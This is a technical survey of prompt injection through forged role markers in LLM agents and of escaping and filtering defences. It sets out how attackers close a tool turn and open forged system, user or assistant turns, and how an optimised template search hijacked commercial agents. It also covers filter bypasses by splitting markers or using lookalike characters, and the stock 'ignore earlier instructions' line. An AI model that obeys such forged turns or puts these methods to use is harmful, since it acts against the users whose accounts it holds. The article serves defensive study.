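# Escaping role markers in tool output and user text as a defence against prompt injection

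## How messages and tool output become one sequence of tokens

Escaping role markers is a defence against prompt injection, an attack in which a large language model (LLM) follows instructions hidden in text that its operator only wanted it to process. The defence matters most for LLM agents, programs in which a model carries out a task by calling tools, such as a web search or a mail client, and reading the results. Software called a harness builds the model's prompts, runs its tools and returns the results to it. The harness stores the operator's instructions, the user's requests and the contents of a web page separately, so it always has a record of each piece's source. The model, however, receives a single sequence of numbered tokens, in which reserved tokens mark where one speaker stops and the next begins. A stranger who can get a reserved token into the sequence by typing its characters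 into a page that the agent will read can pass off part of that page as a message from the user or the operator. Escaping prevents this by rewriting or encoding untrusted text.

### One session, step by step

Transformers is Hugging Face's software library for running openly released models. Its documentation includes a short example session in *Tool use*, where the harness begins with a list of two messages. Each message has a content, which is a string, and a role, which labels its source. The message with the role "system" is an instruction to answer weather queries in the unit people use at the place in question, and the message with the role "user" is a request for the temperature in Paris. The harness also passes descriptions of two functions the model may request, one for temperature and one for wind speed. The model gets the functions' names, arguments and documentation, but not their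 code.

A language model only continues a sequence of tokens, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* stresses, so the list of messages has to be flattened into one text. The chat template, a small program that comes with a chat model, does this using the format the model was trained on. In its simplest form, as Hugging Face shows it, the template is a three-line loop that prints each message's role and then its content. Templates in real use also write boundary markers and tool descriptions, but the loop copies the content unchanged.

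The template can end the rendered text with a generation prompt, the characters that open an assistant turn. Hugging Face warns that without this prompt, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. The tokenizer then splits the text into tokens and replaces each with its id, a whole number that identifies an entry in the model's vocabulary. Each id selects a vector of numbers learned in training, and the model computes with these vectors.

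For the Paris question, the model (Hermes-2-Pro-Llama-3-8B in the example) produces a tag that opens a tool call, a line of structured data that names the temperature function with "Paris, France" and "celsius" as arguments, a closing tag and an end-of-turn marker. The model only outputs text and cannot run the function, so the harness has to find the call in the output, run the function and append two messages to its list. The first has the assistant role and records the call, and the second has the role "tool" and contains the string "22". The process then repeats with all four messages. The template renders them, the tokenizer converts them, and the model answers that it is 22°C in Paris. Hugging Face's *Messages and Special Tokens*, part of a course on agents, calls the back-and-forth of a chat a "UI abstraction" because every turn goes into one prompt.

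The security problem comes from the tool message. In this example, the message holds "22", a fixed number returned by a toy function. In a deployed agent, it holds a web page, an email or a file that anyone may have written, and the template copies that into the text in the same way.

### What a boundary looks like

A marker is the text that opens or closes a role's turn, a tool call, a tool result or the model's reasoning. Markers vary between model families. Even Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which are built on the same base model, use different ones. According to Hugging Face, either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers.

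| Model | What opens a user message | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | the capitals INST in square brackets | the same, with a slash before the letters |
| Zephyr-7B | the word "user" inside vertical bars and angle brackets | a general end-of-sequence marker |
| Qwen3 | a general start-of-message marker, then the word "user" as plain text | a general end-of-message marker |

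In Mistral's format, the assistant's reply has no opening marker and starts where the user's message closes. In Qwen3's format, every turn opens with the same marker, and the plain word after it shows whose turn it is. A list of dangerous strings written for one model family is therefore of little use for another.

A role marker often has a control token, a vocabulary entry that the model's developers have reserved for it, with its own id and learned vector. Ordinary subwords, the tokens that encode the words and word fragments of normal text, can also spell out the marker's characters. Simon Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, printed both encodings for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model. The marker that opens the assistant's turn can become either the single id 32001 or the six ids 529, 29989, 465, 22137, 29989 and 29958. Zhan, Song and colleagues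 (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, report that the twelve characters of Qwen3's start marker can likewise become one reserved token or six subwords. Both versions decode to identical text, so the request, the served text and the audit log look the same whichever one the model received.

Control tokens are partly a security measure. Mistral AI's *Control Tokens* describes an earlier scheme in which the INST markers were ordinary text, perhaps three tokens each, and the tokenizer encoded them together with the surrounding text. A user who typed a marker into a message produced the same tokens as the template and broke the format. After its first tokenizer version, Mistral gave each marker an id that the code inserts directly. Mistral argues that users will never inject a marker because it exists only as an id, with no corresponding string. That holds as long as no other software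 converts the marker's text into its id, but some of the most widely used software does this by default.

Agents need other boundaries besides those between speakers. A tool-protocol token is a control token that delimits a tool call or a tool result. The tags around the model's request in the Paris session mark such a boundary. A reasoning tag opens or closes the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. Harnesses often keep this text in a separate field, named "reasoning_content" for Qwen models and "thinking" for Gemma models, and the template then places it in the sequence. According to Hugging Face, if a harness supplies the first words of the answer, the reasoning block closes before generation starts and the model cannot continue inside it.

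### The lookup that comes first

A tokenizer in Hugging Face's format keeps a table of added tokens, which are literal strings, including role markers, that each have their own id. The source code of *fastokens 0.2.0*, an independent library that reads the same format, shows how the table works. The code first searches the text for strings in the table and replaces each match with its id. Only the text between matches goes through the usual steps that split it into subwords. One of the library's tests joins "hello", a registered separator and "world" without spaces, and checks that the result is a piece of text, the separator's id (42) and another piece of text.

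The search for role markers compares only characters. The template has already merged the system message, the user's question and the web page into one string, which doesn't record who wrote which part. A marker typed by a stranger therefore gets the same id, and the same learned vector, as one written by the template. Zhan and colleagues suggest why this makes the stranger's text so effective. During the later stages of training, the reserved markers appear only at genuine boundaries, so their vectors can become a learned signal that a new turn with instructions has begun. A forged turn, which is untrusted text that uses markers to imitate a message from another role, also carries this signal if its markers receive the reserved ids.

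Hugging Face's *Tokenizer* documents the same default: the tokenizer never splits special tokens unless the option "split_special_tokens" is on. The documentation also treats "special" as a flag separate from membership in the table, so a token that loses the flag stays an added token and the tokenizer still keeps it whole. The code of *fastokens 0.2.0* likewise records the flag but ignores it during the search. Zhan and colleagues point out that many configurations do not declare their tool-protocol tokens special, which means the option does not affect those tokens.

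The standard encoding function in OpenAI's tokenizer library, tiktoken, instead raises an error when it meets text that spells a special token, at least in the copy of the source that GeneNetwork hosts. Such tokens can trick a model into unwanted behaviour, according to a comment in the code. Raising an error is safer than accepting the marker, but it would let anyone halt an agent by putting a marker on a web page, unless the harness catches the error and encodes the text some other way.

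Many harness developers never call a tokenizer. They send messages to a serving program, which renders and encodes them. Zhan and colleagues report that vLLM, a common serving program, passes a marker inside a tool result to the model as the reserved id, so a harness can have this weakness even if its developers wrote no tokenizer code.

### Who controls what

The threat model assumes that the attacker controls only the characters of one user message or one tool result. In the version that Zhan and colleagues use, the attacker controls a single tool result in an otherwise ordinary session and cannot change the system prompt, the user's task, the tool descriptions or the server configuration. The attacker succeeds when the agent calls a tool that the attacker named. The attacker can easily find the right markers, at least for openly released models, because the template comes with the model.

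A user who forges a system turn inside their own message is trying to get past limits the operator has set. A system turn forged inside a tool result is usually the work of a third party, and the user is the victim, because the agent acts with the user's files, accounts and permissions. A chatbot without tools mostly faces the first problem, while an agent faces both.

The defender controls rendering, which covers what happens to a string before and while the template copies it. A defender who also hosts the model controls the tokenizer, and so decides whether the attacker's characters become one reserved id or several subwords. The attacker cannot make that choice. A harness that sends its messages to a hosted service can alter only the strings. The provider then applies its own template and tokenizer, often without exposing them. Zhan and colleagues exclude services that accept only strings,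 so their measurements apply to defenders who host the model themselves.

### How far the comparison with SQL injection goes

Programs query databases in a language called SQL. In an SQL injection, a program pastes a visitor's text into a query, the text contains characters that end the data field early, and the database executes the rest as a command. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described the same fault in tokenizers in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, where he wrote that parsing special tokens out of input strings leads at worst to vulnerabilities "equivalent to SQL injection attacks". With its default settings, the Llama 3 tokenizer added a beginning-of-text token (id 128000) before his example string and turned the end-of-text marker he had typed inside the string into the real control token (id 128001). He wanted library authors to stop parsing markers from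 strings altogether and to let only separate code insert them. He guessed that around half of existing code had bugs of this sort.

Willison took up the comparison in August 2024 and said it explained something that had confused him for most of a year. He thought Hugging Face's function for applying a chat template should handle the problem, though he wanted confirmation. The documentation gives little reason to think it does, because the function formats the messages as text before tokenizing them on request, and tokenization by default keeps special tokens whole wherever they appear in that text.

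Carlini (2023) had described the idea about a year earlier in *Little Bobby ‹|endoftext|›*, after asking GPT-4 about an older model's tokenizer and getting an answer about obesity. Carlini called the cause a new form of command injection.

The comparison with SQL injection is exact for the tokenizer. It is a parser with a fixed table of symbols that count as syntax, and it can parse data as syntax because both arrive in one string. Programmers stopped SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the database the command and the visitor's text separately, so the text can never become a command. A harness can do the equivalent by inserting the reserved ids itself and encoding untrusted text with ordinary subwords only.

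After that the comparison breaks down, because a database engine has to follow a fixed grammar and a language model does not. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that a model makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions and only ever predicts the next token. He doubts that anyone will eliminate prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminated SQL injection, and he calls the comparison dangerous because it encourages people to expect this. He prefers to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into using them on their behalf.

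He is right about the model, though "no distinction" needs a qualification for role boundaries. A reserved id changes the input, and training teaches the model to respond to it, but nothing enforces that response. A model can ignore a genuine boundary. It can also act on one that is only spelled out in subwords, as Qwen3-8B often did in the tests by Zhan and colleagues. Correct encoding guarantees which ids reach the model, but not how the model interprets the text.

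### Indirect prompt injection and how researchers measure it

Most attacks on agents are indirect prompt injections, in which the attacker hides instructions in content the agent will read, such as a web page, a retrieved document or a tool result. The attacker needs no access to the agent. David C gives the example of a job candidate who hides a sentence in a CV telling a recruiter's CV-scoring model to ignore its instructions and approve the interview. That attack contains no role marker, but an attacker can also use markers to forge a turn, so that the same sentence appears to come from someone with more authority. A defence against markers can therefore weaken indirect injection without ending it.

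The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the model follows the injected instructions. Benchmarks differ in what they count as success, and most of the figures for forged turns in agents come from two of them.

InjecAgent pairs a user's task with a simulated tool response that contains an injected instruction to call a harmful tool or send the user's data to the attacker. It counts the attack as successful if the agent then calls the attacker's tool.

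AgentDojo runs complete tasks over many turns, in which the tools really run. It counts an attack as successful only when a security check finds that the injected goal has been reached.

Rates from InjecAgent and AgentDojo are therefore not directly comparable. If an agent makes the attacker's call but then fails to finish the job, InjecAgent counts it as compromised and AgentDojo counts it as safe. Zhan and colleagues use both benchmarks and compare different encodings of the same injection within each one, so the same criterion applies to every encoding in a comparison.

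## What a forged turn does to an agent

When an agent fetches a web page, the template places the page inside a tool turn. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) describes a ranking that developers increasingly train agents to follow, with the system message first, then the user, the assistant, and finally tool output. A forged turn moves a sentence from the bottom of this ranking to a higher position.

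### Three moves in one string

The attacker controls a single string, so the whole forgery has to fit inside it. The string first closes the tool's turn early, with the markers that the template places at the end of a genuine result. The text after them no longer looks like retrieved content, so the model's training to distrust instructions in tool output may not apply to it.

The string then opens a turn with more authority. ChatInject opens a system turn to cancel earlier instructions, then a user turn with the attacker's request. In *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026) put a forged assistant reply before the forged user request. The agent then appears to have already dealt with the tool result, so the attacker's request looks like the next task in the conversation.

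Finally, the string closes the forged turn and returns control to the model. A user's request is naturally followed by a reply, which in an agent can be a tool call. The rest of the real page and the real end of the tool turn still follow the forgery, but this leftover text often doesn't expose it.

Chang and colleagues looked for the effect in attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token when it produces the next one. They compared attention on the user's instruction with attention on the attacker's. Adding the template raised the attacker's share from 47.38% to 54.46% in Qwen-3 and from 48.59% to 67.90% in GPT-oss. They offer this shift as the mechanism, but the evidence is too weak to establish that, because a model about to obey an instruction would probably attend to it more, whatever made it obey.

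Researchers first used injected special tokens for jailbreaks, which get a model to produce what its safety training forbids. Promptfoo, which sells testing tools, lists *Virtual context*, a preprint on this technique, in its catalogue as affecting both open and closed models. Chang and colleagues summarise ChatBug as showing that replacing a template's special tokens can break a model's safety training.

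### How much the markers add

ChatInject keeps the attacker's words the same and changes only their formatting. The plain-text version starts with a line telling the model to ignore all earlier instructions, then gives the attacker's instruction. The forged version uses the target model's own template to put that line in a system turn and the instruction in a user turn. Chang and colleagues ran both on 1,054 InjecAgent cases and 389 AgentDojo cases from its Slack, travel and banking settings. The table gives the attack success rates, in per cent, for the six models with public templates. The "forged dialogue" is a longer version of the attack.

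| Model | AgentDojo: plain text | AgentDojo: forged turn | AgentDojo: forged dialogue | InjecAgent: plain text | InjecAgent: forged turn | InjecAgent: forged dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 17.5 | 54.8 | 80.5 | 8.5 | 39.4 | 65.9 |
| GPT-oss | 0.3 | 51.4 | 55.5 | 0.0 | 14.2 | 16.9 |
| Llama-4 | 1.0 | 17.2 | 11.1 | 50.1 | 79.4 | 88.3 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.3 | 20.3 | 48.1 | 0.0 | 57.3 | 71.5 |
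| Kimi-K2 | 5.9 | 29.3 | 13.9 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 61.0 |
| Grok-2 | 6.1 | 19.3 | 24.7 | 16.5 | 17.7 | 10.4 |

Across the six models, the average attack success rate on AgentDojo was 5.18% with plain text and 32.05% with the forged turn. On InjecAgent, it was 15.13% and 45.90%. Qwen-3 also completed fewer of AgentDojo's user tasks, falling from 80.7% with no attack to 50.9% under the plain-text attack and 28.3% under the forged turn.

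The rise is large partly because the baseline is weak. Deng and colleagues tried the same plain-text opening line on AgentDojo against eight models, and it succeeded in only 4.38% of cases. A more courteous message that claimed to come from the user succeeded in 39.86%. ChatInject therefore measures what markers add to a fairly poor attack, and an attacker who writes better prose may gain less from them. It still tests the markers fairly, because the wording stays fixed.

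Grok-2's template marks roles with only a light separator and plain words, which Chang and colleagues suggest gives a forged turn less authority. That would explain why the attack success rate hardly changed on InjecAgent, but the rate tripled on AgentDojo, which is puzzling.

The forged dialogue puts a whole conversation into one tool result. For each attack, Chang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write a seven-turn exchange in which a forged user explains why the action is necessary and breaks it into harmless-looking steps, and a forged assistant agrees to carry it out. This raised the average success rate further, to 52.33% on InjecAgent, but on AgentDojo it worked less often against Llama-4 and Kimi-K2 than the single forged turn did. When plain speaker labels replaced the role markers, the same conversation still succeeded against Qwen-3 in 60.9% of AgentDojo cases, more than the single forged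 turn. A defence that neutralises markers would not stop that version of the attack.

Tool-protocol tokens can also help an attacker. When Chang and colleagues added forged tool-call tags to the single forged turn, the attack's success rate rose on every model they tried except GPT-oss on AgentDojo, where Qwen-3 reached 69.4%. Adding forged reasoning instead of the tags also raised the rate on most models. The tool-tag result is a problem for defenders because the tokenizer's usual safety option often skips those tokens.

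### Whether the exact characters matter

Chang and colleagues rewrote the forged markers with Unicode characters that look like the originals but have different codes, then repeated the AgentDojo test. The attack's success rate fell from 54.8% to 17.5% on Qwen-3, exactly the plain-text rate, from 51.4% to 0.3% on GPT-oss, and from 17.2% to 1.5% on Llama-4. The rewritten markers look the same or nearly the same to a person, but they don't match the strings in a tokenizer that searches for exact matches.

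The substitution changes the characters as well as the ids, so the test cannot establish that the reserved ids cause the whole effect. A model may fail to recognise a marker written in odd characters. Chang and colleagues also ran their models through hosted services that accept text, so they did not control which ids the models received. A cleaner experiment would hold the text constant and change only the encoding. Deng and colleagues did something close to this on one model and found that splitting the markers hardly weakened their attack.

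Injections that use another model's template have mixed results, and many of that template's markers have no reserved id in the target's vocabulary. These injections often did worse than plain text on InjecAgent but often did better on AgentDojo, though usually well short of the target's own template. On AgentDojo, Qwen-3's template raised the attack success rate on GPT-oss from 0.3% to 10.8%, compared with 51.4% for GPT-oss's own template.

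Keeping the template secret did not protect closed models. With GPT-oss's template, the attack success rate on GPT-4o rose from 6.4% to 40.1% on AgentDojo. Chang and colleagues infer that closed models use templates similar to those of related open models. That cannot be the full explanation, since attacks on Grok-3 in InjecAgent succeeded most often with the template of Google's Gemma-3 (50.9%) and much less often with Grok-2's (19.7%). An attacker who does not know which model is in use can also combine several templates in one string, which worked better than plain text on all three models that Chang and colleagues tested.

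### Searching for a template automatically

Deng and colleagues built Phantom, a system that searches for the most effective template without changing the attacker's instruction. It optimises three strings: the first leads from the tool output to the forged assistant reply, the second leads from that reply to the forged user request, and the third ends the request.

The search starts from 78 public templates. Language models rewrite these into 3,833 distinct versions, and fixed rules then vary details such as spacing, capitals and brackets to produce more than 20,000. Trying them all against a commercial model would be expensive, so Phantom trains a small model, based on Qwen3-0.6B, to compress each template into a short list of numbers and to rebuild the template from that list. Similar templates get similar numbers. Bayesian optimisation, a standard method for expensive searches, then uses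 the results so far to choose the next list to try, and Phantom turns that list back into a template.

Phantom scores each template with a quick counting test. The model must number its replies, and after its first reply it reads a document containing a forged exchange that includes a second. If the model numbers its next reply 3 rather than 2, it has treated the forged reply as its own. Defenders could use the same test, since it detects role confusion without prompting the model to do anything harmful.

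Across eight models on AgentDojo, Phantom succeeded in 79.76% of cases, against 54.09% for a fixed template from a related open model and 38.46% for ChatInject's format. Seven were closed models from the GPT, Qwen and Gemini families, and the eighth was the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2. On GPT-4.1, Phantom's success rate was 90.46%. On Gemini-3-Flash, the best plain-language attack succeeded in 3.50% of cases and Phantom in 90.69%, so the model's resistance to persuasive text evidently did not carry over to forged structure. Phantom's rate was lower on Gemini-2.5-Flash, at 38.77%, which Deng and colleagues attribute to that model's limited ability to carry out complicated injected tasks.

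These figures describe an attacker who gets many attempts. According to an appendix, the standard search uses direct feedback from the target model, and the counting test guides a variant that takes fewer resources. The fixed templates were not tuned this way, so part of Phantom's lead comes from the tuning. In AgentDojo's Workspace setting, the variant did about as well as the full search on most models, but on Gemini-3-Flash it reached only 35.06%, compared with 72.73%.

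The Phantom attack succeeded against Qwen-Flash more often with reasoning mode on in three of AgentDojo's four settings. In banking, its success rate rose from 75.69% to 91.67%.

Deng and colleagues also tested the attack outside the benchmark, on 942 commercial agents inside a large technology company. They found 70 distinct vulnerabilities, including data theft and the execution of arbitrary commands. This is a count of vulnerabilities, so it is hard to compare with an 80% success rate. In one case they placed a forged turn in the comments of a public web page. When an agent on Alibaba Cloud's AgentBay read the page to summarise it, they gained full control of the cloud desktop the agent was using. The provider confirmed the flaw.

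### Why warnings and detectors fall short

Some defences only add text to the prompt. Chang and colleagues tested three on Qwen-3 and Grok-3: a warning not to follow instructions in tool output, a pair of symbols around each tool result with an instruction to obey nothing between them, and a repeat of the user's request after the result. The warning even mentioned text formatted as chat roles. Forged turns succeeded more often against these defences than plain-text injection did with no defence. Deng and colleagues also tested symbols around the tool output. Phantom's success rate on GPT-4.1 in the Workspace setting was 76.62% with them and 75.97% without. A likely reason is that a rule about tool output helps only while the model treats the text as tool output.

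A filter that stripped XML-like tags did little better on Qwen-Flash, where Phantom's rate fell from 55.84% to 50.00%. The search had found variants that the filter did not recognise.

Detectors, which are separate classifiers that scan each tool result, cut attack success in both papers. In ChatInject's tests they caught the persuasive dialogue more often when it contained markers, so they seem to react largely to the markers. However, a detector that flags a result removes all of it, including data the agent needed. In Deng and colleagues' tests of GPT-4o, this harm is clearest under the plain-language attack, where a detector cut completed user tasks from 77.92% to 37.01%. Under Phantom, completion was already down to 24.03% without a detector and fell to 15.58% with one.

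### Crashed servers and polluted conversations

Control tokens in untrusted text can also do damage before the model generates any output. In *Token Injection*, a 2025 talk at the Black Hat Europe security conference, Ding, Xu and colleagues showed that short text messages could crash several inference servers, the programs that serve models.

Models that accept images or video use placeholder tokens to mark where that data belongs in the sequence. If a message spells out a placeholder but contains no image, the vLLM server counts one image, looks up its dimensions in an empty list and fails with an uncaught error. OSV's *vLLM Vulnerable to Remote DoS via Special-Token Placeholders* (2026) notes that in some deployments the worker process exits, reducing capacity until someone restarts it by hand. In TensorRT-LLM, a first request corrupted the server's state and a second crashed the process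 running on the graphics card. Ollama read memory out of bounds and crashed immediately.

The abstract of the Black Hat talk *Token Injection* (2025) adds SGLang, MLX and Hugging Face's TGI to the affected servers, along with cloud platforms from NVIDIA, Google, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Meta and OpenRouter. It also mentions interrupted chats and "context pollution" as possible effects. Ding and colleagues ran automated black-box tests for a more serious problem, a way to read or alter other users' conversations, but found none.

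Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft had fixed their platforms by the time of the talk, but the developers of SGLang, TensorRT-LLM, TGI and Ollama had not responded. MLX's developers did not consider the problem a vulnerability, and Meta classed it as a way for users to disrupt only their own service. The slides also list vLLM as fixed, but MITRE's *vLLM* (2026), an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, lists every version from 0.6.1 up to but not including 0.20.0 as vulnerable. Because that entry is more recent, version 0.20.0 or newer is the safer choice for anyone running vLLM.

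The published demonstrations put an image placeholder in a user's message. A tool result normally passes through the same template and tokenizer, so an agent that reads a web page containing the placeholder could probably trigger the same fault in an unpatched server, even if the page's author never contacts that server. A harness that escapes only role markers would let the placeholder through, because image placeholders are not role markers.

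## Removing or rewriting markers in the text

A harness that cannot choose token ids can still change the characters of untrusted text before the template copies them. *Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) compares three ways to do this. Stripping deletes each marker, masking replaces it with a placeholder, and escaping swaps some of its characters for others that look almost the same.

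### One log line, three treatments

Suppose a model opens each user turn with the marker "@@user@@". An agent running on that model reads an error log that contains the marker only because a parser stopped there, with no attack involved.

| Treatment | Text that reaches the template |
|---|---|
| None | Parser stopped at @@user@@ on line 12. |
| Strip | Parser stopped at on line 12. |
| Mask | Parser stopped at [removed] on line 12. |
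| Escape | Parser stopped at ＠＠user＠＠ on line 12. |

The tokenizer turns an untreated marker into its reserved id, so a user turn appears to begin in the middle of the log. All three treatments prevent this. The escaped line uses full-width @ signs, which are different Unicode characters from the ordinary @, so an exact search for the marker does not match the escaped line.

The treatments differ in how much the model can still learn from the line. Stripping the marker removes the information about where the parser stopped and leaves little sign that anything is missing. Masking it shows that something was there, but not what. Escaping it keeps the line readable, but a model that copies the marker into a search or a bug report will copy the wrong characters.

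Some filters remove more than the marker. *SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) describes a rule-based filter for tool-using agents that deletes plain-text role headers and replaces a forged turn, including the text it wraps, with a placeholder. The filter also records some of what it removes, including instructions addressed to the agent. SPILLWAY refuses actions with suspicious targets, and a local model can overturn some of those refusals, but not if the target appears in the removed text. When Lim and colleagues ran the system without the filter, the local model approved a transfer to the attacker's account during a bill-payment task.

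A harness that calls a hosted service accepting only strings has no alternative to these methods. Developers who let users choose the model server are in a similar position, because they do not know which tokenizer will process the text. Some hosted services do not filter control tokens out of the input, although *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* (McCauley, Schulz and colleagues, 2026) reports that most recent providers do.

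### Fragments that join up

Deleting a marker can create a new one, a problem that masking and escaping avoid. The string "@@us@@user@@er@@" contains one complete marker, in the middle. If a filter deletes it, the fragments "@@us" and "er@@" join to form "@@user@@". An attacker who knows that a harness deletes markers in a single pass can therefore get a marker through by splitting it around another one.

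A filter is safe if its output never contains a marker, which deleting every marker found in a single pass does not guarantee. Let *f* be a filter that changes every text containing a marker on its list and leaves all other texts alone. A second pass changes the output *f(x)* only if a marker remains in it, so the filter is safe for every input exactly when *f(f(x)) = f(x)* for all *x*. Single-pass deletion fails this test on the string above, where the first pass leaves "@@user@@" and the second leaves nothing.

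The equation is a convenient test because a developer can check it on any text without knowing how the filter works. It does not suit filters that also change other text. HTML escaping, for example, replaces an ampersand with a code that begins with an ampersand, so a second pass changes the text again even if the first left no marker.

One way to meet the requirement is to repeat the deletion until the text stops changing. The loop must end because every pass that deletes something shortens the text. It can be slow, however, because an attacker can nest thousands of markers inside one another so that each pass removes just one. A limit on the length of tool results is therefore sensible.

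Replacement needs only one pass. Masking turns the string into "@@us[removed]er@@", where the placeholder keeps the fragments apart. This works as long as the placeholder contains no marker and no marker contains the placeholder's first or last character. Escaping also keeps the fragments apart, because the altered characters stay between them, but the new characters must not complete another marker. For example, DeepSeek's tool tags contain full-width bars, as Zhan and colleagues note, so a rule that only replaces ordinary bars with full-width ones could turn a harmless imitation of a DeepSeek marker into a real one.

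*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) describes a research system that accepts a developer's prompt and untrusted data as separate inputs and joins them with five reserved tokens. Before joining them, the system repeatedly deletes the five corresponding strings from the data until none remain.

The filter also deletes a sixth string, two hash signs in a row. The format that StruQ adapts marked its sections with three hash signs, and Chen and colleagues found that attackers could use two as a fake delimiter with some success. Deleting them also damages ordinary Markdown headings. A second-level heading (`##`) loses its marker, and a third-level heading (`###`) becomes a top-level one (`#`).

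### What belongs on the list

A marker filter can aim only to stop untrusted text from producing reserved ids, or it can also aim to remove lookalikes, which have the shape of a marker but map to no reserved id. The two aims need very different lists of strings.

For the narrower aim, a list of exact strings can work well. Yang and colleagues generated 16,415 altered copies of real markers by changing the case, inserting spaces and invisible zero-width characters, substituting full-width characters and applying the four standard forms of Unicode normalisation. With no defence, 27.3% of them still put a reserved id into the sequence. String filters that listed the markers blocked every one. This is not very surprising, because a tokenizer that searches for exact strings also ignores most altered copies.

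The list of markers to remove or rewrite has to be complete for the model in use, and the differences between model families can be small. Qwen3 and Seed-OSS both put tags around tool calls, but Zhan and colleagues note that Seed-OSS adds the prefix "seed:" inside its tags. A developer who writes the list by hand will probably miss some markers. It is safer to read them from the added-token table of the server's tokenizer, which also contains tool tags, reasoning tags and image placeholders. If a harness does not know which model the server runs, it has to combine the lists for every family it supports and update them as new models appear.

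Exact matching also fails if other software changes the text after the filter runs. Unicode normalisation rewrites different encodings of the same text into one standard form. Two of its four forms, NFKC and NFKD, turn full-width characters into ordinary ones. If an attacker writes "＠＠user＠＠", the filter in the example finds nothing to remove, and later normalisation turns the string into the real marker. The same step would undo the escaping in the table above, because the escaped log line contains that string. Removing zero-width characters after the filter runs can rejoin a marker that they had split, and decoding HTML codes can restore one that HTML escaping had broken. The filter should therefore run immediately before the template copies the text.

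*enclawed* (2026), a framework for hardening AI assistants, filters text in five steps. It first replaces control characters, then deletes characters that change the direction of text, and then deletes zero-width characters. Next, it looks for lines that begin with a role name and a colon, such as "user:", and puts a label in front of them to mark them as content. The last step keeps a line of three backticks from closing the code block that holds the untrusted text. Taken literally, the first step would also replace line breaks, which the later steps need, so the code presumably leaves them in place.

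The label in the fourth step suits colon-based markers because it keeps the original lines intact, and interview transcripts and support logs contain many lines that begin with a speaker's name. Deleting zero-width characters does more harm, since Persian and several Indian scripts need some of them for correct spelling.

A harness can avoid some of this damage by searching a simplified copy of the text and changing only the matching parts of the original. openskynet's *external-content.ts* converts many unusual brackets to plain ones before it searches for the tags the harness puts around outside content. It also matches tags that have a space, tab or line break in place of an underscore, because a model may still treat such a variant as a real boundary.

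No list can include every string that resembles a marker, because there is no limit to the number of such strings. Chen and colleagues attacked their own system, StruQ, with nine close variants of its delimiters, changing the number of hash signs, the spacing, the capitals or the colon, adding typing errors or using synonyms. The best variant succeeded in 96% of cases against models without StruQ, as often as the exact delimiters did, but in only 1% against the full system. Most of this reduction must come from StruQ's other component, training that teaches the model to ignore instructions in data, because the filter removes only the strings on its list.

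### Web escaping in a prompt

Some harnesses escape untrusted text by accident, because they use tools made for web pages. Handlebars is a templating language that fills slots in a fixed text. If the developer writes a slot with two braces, Handlebars rewrites angle brackets, quotation marks, ampersands and equals signs in the inserted value as HTML codes. With three braces, it inserts the value unchanged. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (Rashidi, 2026) reports that Handlebars is the default format for prompt templates in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, and that its documentation presents the two-brace form as the safe one.

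Rashidi tested whether that form also protects a prompt, using seven delimiter families, including a control with no markers. Each of 16 scenarios gave the model an ordinary task (such as translation or email triage), an untrusted document and a secret to keep. The injected text told the model either to drop the task and print a code word or to reveal the secret. Rashidi ran every combination three times on each of four models, for a total of 5,760 trials, including the attack-free controls.

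Before running any model, Rashidi checked which markers the escaping left unchanged. The table shows the result alongside the code-word attack's success rate on GPT-4o mini.

| Delimiter family | Markers that survive escaping | Attack success, unescaped | Attack success, escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No markers | not applicable | 88% | 90% |
| Markdown headings | all | 88% | 88% |
| "Human:" and "Assistant:" | all | 100% | 100% |
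| Llama-2 | one third | 33% | 0% |
| ChatML (the format Qwen uses) | none | 15% | 10% |
| Llama-3 | none | 56% | 12% |
| XML tags | none | 94% | 75% |

HTML escaping breaks every role marker that depends on angle brackets, because HTML uses those characters for its own tags. It leaves colons, hash signs and square brackets unchanged because they have no such role. The attack became less successful only in the model families whose markers the escaping changed. A developer who follows the Handlebars documentation therefore gets this protection only if the model's markers depend on angle brackets, and the documentation does not warn of this.

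Escaping had a small effect overall. Across all seven families, it reduced the success of the code-word attack from 68% to 54% on GPT-4o mini and from 97% to 91% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. On GPT-4.1 mini, success fell from 96% to 94%, a difference that could be chance, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never printed the code word. For the attack on the secret, escaping made no statistically significant difference on any model. The code-word attack can also work without markers. In the control row, a bare instruction succeeded against GPT-4o mini about nine times out of ten. The control row is not a perfect comparison for the other rows, because each family also changed the markers around the developer's own instructions.

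Rashidi sent each finished prompt as a single user message to a hosted service, so the markers reached the model as ordinary text. The experiment therefore measures how models respond to a marker's text rather than to its reserved token ID. Rashidi expects escaping to matter more on servers that convert typed markers into control tokens. That is plausible for angle-bracket formats, but the study did not test it.

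### The cost to legitimate text

Filters also change harmless text. Yang and colleagues first measured this on 296 ordinary items, covering sentiment, logical inference and questions about a passage. Five models averaged 89.1% accuracy with no defence and between 88.6% and 89.1% with the three string methods. Such filters leave text without markers unchanged, so there was little in these items for them to damage.

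Yang and colleagues then built a delimiter fidelity probe, a set of 200 questions about text that contains markers. Each question includes a short block of text in a user message, such as a gateway log entry that records a whole prompt, including the model's own markers. The model must copy the block exactly, name the first marker, count the markers or replace each one with "REDACTED". The last row of the table shows their own method, which leaves each marker's characters unchanged and encodes them as ordinary subwords.

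| Treatment | Copy | Name the first | Count | Redact | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 20.0% | 6.4% | 0.8% | 8.5% |
| Strip | 0.0% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| Mask | 0.0% | 9.2% | 32.8% | 50.0% | 23.0% |
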